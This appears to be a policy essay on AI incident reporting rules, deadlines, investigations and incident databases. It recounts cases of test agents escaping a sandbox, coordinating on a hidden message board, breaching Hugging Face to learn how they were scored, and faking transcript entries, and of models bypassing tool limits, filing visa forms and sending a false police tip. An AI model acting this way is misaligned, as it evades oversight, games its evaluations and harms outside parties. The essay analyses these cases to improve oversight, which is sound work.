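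For the leaked chats, older laws work better than AI laws. The EU's data protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to tell the regulator. All 50 US states require notice to individuals when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, according to Merken and Scarcella. But a chat can be private without containing any of the listed types. A publicly traded company must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That rule will become relevant to Anthropic, which filed for a public offering in October.

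The agent's escape is the hardest case in Europe. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue about which describes an agent that gets onto a live website. OpenAI's agents raised similar questions when they breached Hugging Face in July. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required a report of that breach but may not require one for future incidents.

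### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't limit how long the company takes to discover it. Hoefer recounts that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay, most of which came before any legal deadline would have begun.

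Suppose a company takes 70 days to notice an event. Under California's 15-day deadline, the state may not hear of it for 85 days. A three-day deadline would reduce this to 73 days. If the deadline stayed at 15 days but the company noticed the event in 35, the state would know within 50. Regulators who want earlier warnings should therefore ask how companies monitor their agents as well as how fast they report.

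New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry can postpone the deadline. A better rule would require a short notice once the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, and a full report after it has investigated. California already lets developers amend a report, so an early notice need not be complete.

### Broad and narrow definitions

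*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much broader definition. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours. If the developer had claimed there that agents cannot leave their test network, the escape in the example would count even though it did no harm.

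This definition covers early warnings and adapts to each model. But it also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a developer that claims only that catastrophe is unlikely has made fewer claims that an event could weaken, so it has less to report. For the definition to work, a government agency would first have to check that the claims were specific.

Apollo Research, which put forward the proposal, compares choosing a definition to a company's handling of cyberattacks. A narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one slows staff down while they decide whether it applies. If ten developers each had 1,000 near misses a month and an official needed an hour to read each report, the agency would need about 67 people working 150 hours a month to read them all. If developers instead sent monthly counts by type and full reports on only the most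 serious 1%, 13 or 14 people could examine the full reports properly, allowing 20 hours per report.

Counts would still reveal some useful patterns. If a model's blocked attempts to leave a test network rose from 50 a month to 500 after an update, an official could start asking questions without a written account of each attempt. But a company that monitors more closely will find more incidents, so without information about monitoring, the safest developer might appear to be the least safe.

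Legal exposure gives companies a separate reason to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Suppose a report leads to lawsuits that cost a company $5 million. If the company stays silent and others find out, it pays the same $5 million plus a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation in California. Silence then costs less on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds about 83%. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, that threshold would fall to about 33%. A larger fine would also lower it. Whistleblowers and outside evaluators make silence riskier by raising the chance of discovery itself.

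The White House seems to have noticed the problem. In November, the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), reported that task force officials had urged agencies to relax their enforcement policy on cybersecurity incidents and cap regulatory liability for 12 months or longer. The article relies on an unnamed official, who said the old enforcement criteria might discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the same task force had threatened companies that reported late. Its co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for misrepresenting the safety of their products. A developer therefore has reason to wonder how the government will use a candid report. A cap on federal enforcement also wouldn't prevent lawsuits by injured people or state governments.

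### GovAI's seven recommendations

In GovAI's September 2026 brief, Zaheed Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers could object that tests are meant to provoke failures, so a duty to report every failure would punish the companies that test most. SB 53 partly addresses this, since its rule on deception excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour. A broader law could exempt failures that stay within the planned test but still cover agents that act outside it. Workload is a serious objection to reporting near misses, but reporting monthly counts would address most of it.

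GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A company that investigates itself may stop once it has found a convenient cause. But outside investigators need access, skill and the freedom to publish, and an invitation from the company doesn't guarantee all three. A legal power to obtain records would help more than an invitation. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. Governments would probably have to limit investigations to a few cases a year, because not many people can reconstruct what hundreds of agents did.

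GovAI calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and for rules that specify which data developers must preserve. The Philadelphia police could not tell from the tip alone that a model had sent it, and Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents that outside researchers have only alleged to involve OpenAI-linked agents. An identifier attached to each agent's traffic could settle such questions when companies cooperate, but someone who runs a downloaded model could remove it. Preserving logs creates a privacy risk because they may contain customers' prompts. A company could reduce this risk by deleting logs on schedule and exempting only the relevant ones when it suspects an incident.

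To address legal exposure, GovAI proposes a trial of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Critics can object that this shifts the burden to victims. A safe harbour could avoid much of that burden by barring only the report itself as evidence, so that victims could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It should also exclude companies that conceal an incident until a journalist asks about it. To assess how much protection is necessary, the trial would need to compare, for example, the number and quality of reports before and after the protection began.

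Finally, GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan fixes, having someone check that the fixes are made, and making sure the whole industry learns the lessons. Developers may fear that a detailed account will help attackers or competitors. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the exact method of an escape until others have fixed the weakness, but not the type of failure or the safeguard that stopped it. Of the seven recommendations, this one matters most for learning, because the fault remains if nobody follows up on the report.

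### Telling the police about a user

Sometimes the danger comes from the user. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence. Staff considered alerting the Canadian police, but the company decided the conversations did not show credible or imminent planning. OpenAI contacted the police only after the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

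The company then told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria, so a user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company makes a referral. It said it would refer the same account under the new rules. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, and promised to get better at detecting returning users and to set up a direct line to the Canadian police.

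A state incident report would not have prevented this, because the model had not escaped control or caused a catastrophe when the company banned the account. Canadian privacy law allowed but did not require a company to disclose information in an emergency that threatened someone's life. US law also permits emergency disclosures. China's 2023 measures require providers to report users' illegal activity to the authorities. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is unsettled whether a private chat with a model counts as hosting.

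The employer's rule for interviews also applies to referrals. If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a company should refer a user when the chance of an attack exceeds 1/1,000. A company that waits until an attack is more likely than not treats the two errors as equally bad. This reasoning supports a lower threshold than OpenAI used in 2025.

Attackers are so rare, however, that a low threshold produces many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and that software flags 8 of them along with one in 10,000 of the others. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged users is dangerous. If human reviewers then clear 95% of the harmless users and report 7 of the 8 dangerous ones, the police receive about 507 names, and about 500 of them belong to harmless people. Some of these people will be novelists, and others will be in distress and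 may stop confiding in anyone if the police visit them.

California therapists face a similar choice when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, but a therapist has met the patient and can ask another question, while a chatbot company has only the text. The company could send uncertain cases to a crisis service and reserve the police for signs of preparation, such as buying a weapon or studying a school's timetable. Whether OpenAI's new criteria are an improvement or just a lower threshold depends on how many referrals it makes and how many involve a real threat. OpenAI can count its referrals, but it has to learn the outcomes from the police.

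## What incident reports, investigations and counts have shown

California's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so the public evidence comes from companies' announcements, a few outside investigations and databases built from news stories. The most fully documented incident is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### Who noticed the breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. They got online, shared discoveries with one another on an improvised message board, and on 11 July began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data.

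Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on their own systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, several days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on 19 July. The next day, investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

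An internal team at OpenAI had seen early signs in late May, more than seven weeks before that alert, when it observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed. They fixed the immediate problem and the tests resumed. A company's staff can therefore have seen evidence of an incident without anyone in charge knowing there is something to report.

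OpenAI believes that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the result is a poor guide to how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar failure.

### What METR could and could not see

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

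On 21 July OpenAI said the models had broken in to steal the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's August account also describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the answer. An engineer who relied on the first announcement might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would not have addressed the agents' main motive.

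METR's investigation covered only the period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also did not cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, including OpenAI's estimate that better monitoring would have given a day's warning.

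The records also had gaps. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and thinks they cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. METR found no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages, but agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so investigators have to consider whether agents altered the record.

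There was too much text for people to read in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the attacking agents had also run on. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no outright lies from the analysing agents but was not confident that it would have caught them.

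OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its text notes otherwise. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It also says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

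According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry into causes should allow investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such work takes far longer than six days, so METR sees a use for narrower first investigations that quickly establish the basic facts.

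### A notice to the EU but not to California

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, so the law's rule on loss of control did not apply.

It is less clear whether the law's clause on deception applied. It may have, because the agents researched ways to falsify their transcripts and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deceit. But the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and OpenAI would have had to report their conduct only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a judgement the developer makes first.

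OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, as GovAI's brief recorded, but neither of OpenAI's two posts about the breach explains why. The most likely reason is that the EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It probably would not have covered the visa applications and the police tip that Anthropic disclosed two months later, because filling in a public form does not bypass a security control.

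### Twenty visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

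Other sources gave some of the names. The form was the US visa application that Hoefer described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that models submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and that the State Department had processed none of them when Anthropic discovered them.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

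The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it about 70 days later, in late September, and the police learned of it from Anthropic one to two weeks after that, on 7 October.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 11 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July |
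| Earliest of Anthropic's first three break-ins | April | After a review began on 23 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | After the first review | September |
| Police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | By early October | Early October |

In every row where both gaps can be estimated, detection took longer than notification. The long delay in Philadelphia did little harm because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic had no part in either. If a detective had received the tip, the police could have spent 81 days treating an invented witness as a real one. An incident report should therefore record what stopped the harm as well as how much harm occurred, since a spam filter might let the next tip through.

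### How public databases collect cases

The public incident databases could find all these events through news coverage. The AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and researchers, accepts submissions from anyone and encourages them with a leaderboard. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, searches reputable news media for reports of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the databases' definitions. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, though its monitor also lists hazards. A third collection, AIAAIC, includes events that potentially cause harm.

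The police tip could therefore be an incident in one database and at most a hazard in another. The databases also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents but is usually counted as one incident. The 20 visa applications could count as one incident, two (May and August) or 20.

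A short entry can also give a misleading cause. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the first three break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic had left an environment connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with a testing partner. But SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5. Someone who read only the summary would not know that the model's behaviour also needed attention.

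The news-based databases together hold thousands of incidents, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says they capture only a fraction of the harm. They contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely scattered ones. If a bank's refusal letters gave the wrong reasons, for example, the databases would probably never include it, because no single letter would be newsworthy.

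### Four problems with raw counts

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with using such databases to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

Incident totals can't be compared if analysts define an incident differently. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period.

The second is that a count can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more popular one. The number of reports is

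uses × rate of harm per use × share of harms reported.

The table starts with a million uses, one harm per 10,000 uses and one in ten harms reported. It then shows three ways reports could double the following year.

| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Next year, much more use | 4 million | 0.5 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
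| Next year, more attention | 2 million | 0.5 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Next year, less attention | 2 million | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

In the first two versions of the next year, the system has become twice as safe per use. In the last, it has become half as safe, and four times as many people have been harmed. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell the three apart. The rate of harm per use isn't enough either, because hospitals or courts have to deal with everyone who is harmed. If use quadruples while the rate halves, twice as many people are harmed.

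Mengesha and colleagues sort trends into four groups by whether exposure and the rate of harm per use are rising or falling. The two safer versions are "mitigating" because more people use the system but each use is less risky. The last version is "escalating" and calls for an urgent response.

Third, analysts may treat missing data as an absence of harm. Anthropic's searches show how easily this can happen. Before July it had disclosed none of its break-ins. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and a wider scan found a fourth, from January, that the first had missed. The models had not behaved worse between the scans. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

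Finally, the absolute number of reported harms depends heavily on who reports. Trends are more reliable, but only if the share of harms that gets reported stays the same. If one harm in ten is reported every year, for example, reports and harms change by the same percentage. But the share probably rises after an event as prominent as the Hugging Face breach, when people most want to know the trend, because journalists look harder, companies search old logs and governments demand disclosure.

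A case study on chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues shows how unstable incident numbers can be. It sought to estimate the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Their software found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 it found 12 entries, which it estimated to represent 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three were safety tests, so nearly all the cases must come from the other three, which were composite accounts. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Entries rose sixfold and estimated cases at least 5,000-fold, largely because of what organisations chose to say that year.

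Even good estimates leave some doubt about whether the rate of harm has fallen. Comparing the rate in two years requires four numbers, the harms and the uses in each year. Mengesha and colleagues treat each as uncertain by some factor. If the estimates show that the rate halved, their errors are independent, and each could be off by a factor of two in either direction (as a 95% range), the chance that the rate really fell is about 84%. If each could be off by a factor of three, the chance is about 73%. Developers could remove the uncertainty about uses in both years by publishing how often people use their products for each purpose.

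### Reports on medical devices and on medical notes

Medicine has had mandatory reporting for much longer. US rules require medical device makers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. The FDA publishes the reports but warns that they can't be used to calculate rates of harm, for much the same reasons Mengesha and colleagues give.

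If a device predicts a disease, someone can in principle compare its score with the eventual diagnosis. This makes an individual report easier to verify, but no more likely to be made. A nurse who responds to a false alarm can see the error, but a missed case produces no alert, and the patient simply seems to have been diagnosed late. To find the cases that Epic's original sepsis model had missed, researchers compared scores with outcomes across all patients instead of relying on reports. Hospitals can use outcome data in this way to check how much their reports on predictive systems leave out.

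The hospital has no such outcome for a language model scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the medical note. If the note omits a drug allergy and another doctor prescribes that drug six months later, the injury will look like a prescribing error. The recording would show the omission, but only if the hospital still has it and someone listens to it.

Epidemiologists have a method for estimating what reports miss, which needs two groups that look for the same errors separately. In one month, doctors might report 40 omissions in a hospital's notes and pharmacists 50, with ten omissions on both lists. The doctors found ten of the pharmacists' 50, or a fifth. If they found a fifth of all omissions, the total is

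40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

The two lists contain 80 different omissions, so about 120 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because obvious omissions tend to appear on both lists, and this extra overlap makes the estimate too low. Still, a hospital that repeated this calculation every few months could tell whether reports rose because notes got worse or because staff became more attentive.

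### Changes that followed a report

The clearest evidence that reports change practice comes from two weeks in July. Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July helped OpenAI's investigators recognise what their own alert meant. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July then prompted Anthropic to look for the same failure in its own past test runs. Anthropic states that it reviewed 141,006 runs, and it encourages other developers to do likewise. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter that the review began on 23 July, and criticised Anthropic because its earliest case had gone undetected for about three months. Without OpenAI's disclosure, that case might have gone undetected for longer.

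The disclosures also led to fixes. OpenAI's agents had found and exploited flaws in a software package, and OpenAI reported the flaws to the package's maker, which can protect other companies that use it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets out best practices for cybersecurity tests, which reward persistence and often run with some safeguards removed. After the visa applications, Anthropic also restricted its models' access to live websites during tests.

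It is harder to show that the fixes work. In a simulated repeat of one break-in, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what it called concerning rates. Whenever they took such actions, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that takes harmful actions only when it identifies its environment as simulated may be safer than Mythos 5, or it may just be better at recognising tests.

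The dates of the visa applications suggest a limit to how far lessons spread. Models submitted 19 of the 20 in August, after Anthropic had begun reviewing its cybersecurity tests and published the first results. The visa applications came from a different kind of test, but the underlying fault was similar, since a model in either kind could act on the real internet. A report that named this general fault and required the company to look for it everywhere might have prevented the August applications.

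Companies could learn more from each other if AI had a widely used system for collecting near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it has none, unlike older high-risk industries. Companies also can't rely on automatic monitors alone. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of incidents and monitors detected the rest.

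### Measuring whether reporting reduces harm

Comparing states with and without a reporting law won't show whether the law works, because the same few developers serve all of them. Comparing the years before and after a law is little better, since models and their uses change too quickly. The number of reports can't serve as the measure of success either, because a good reporting system should increase it at first.

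Developers could start by measuring how well their monitors detect violations. Each quarter, a separate team could plant 100 harmless rule violations, such as a visit to a forbidden website, in the records of test runs and note how many the monitors find and how long it takes. If the typical delay fell from 70 days to seven, the company would have evidence of progress that doesn't depend on how often its models misbehave. An outside body could also record, for each new incident, whether an earlier public report had described the same cause. If developers learn from the reports, the share of repeats should fall, and it should fall faster for causes described in detail than for those mentioned only in a summary.

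Harm itself is easiest to study among deployers, because there are many of them. Hospitals that use the same AI scribe could report omissions to a central office. A randomly chosen half would receive a monthly account of the faults found elsewhere and how to fix them. Auditors who didn't know which hospitals received it would then compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

To detect a fall in the omission rate from 1% to 0.5%, the trial would need about 4,700 notes in each group if every note were independent. Notes from one hospital share the same staff and settings, so they carry less information. With 200 notes per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.01 between them, the required number rises by a factor of

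1 + 199 × 0.01 ≈ 3,

or to about 70 hospitals in each group. That is a large trial, but one that a national health service or a big scribe vendor could run within a year. If the hospitals that received the accounts had no fewer omissions than the others, the accounts would need to be more useful, or hospitals would need the time and authority to act on them.
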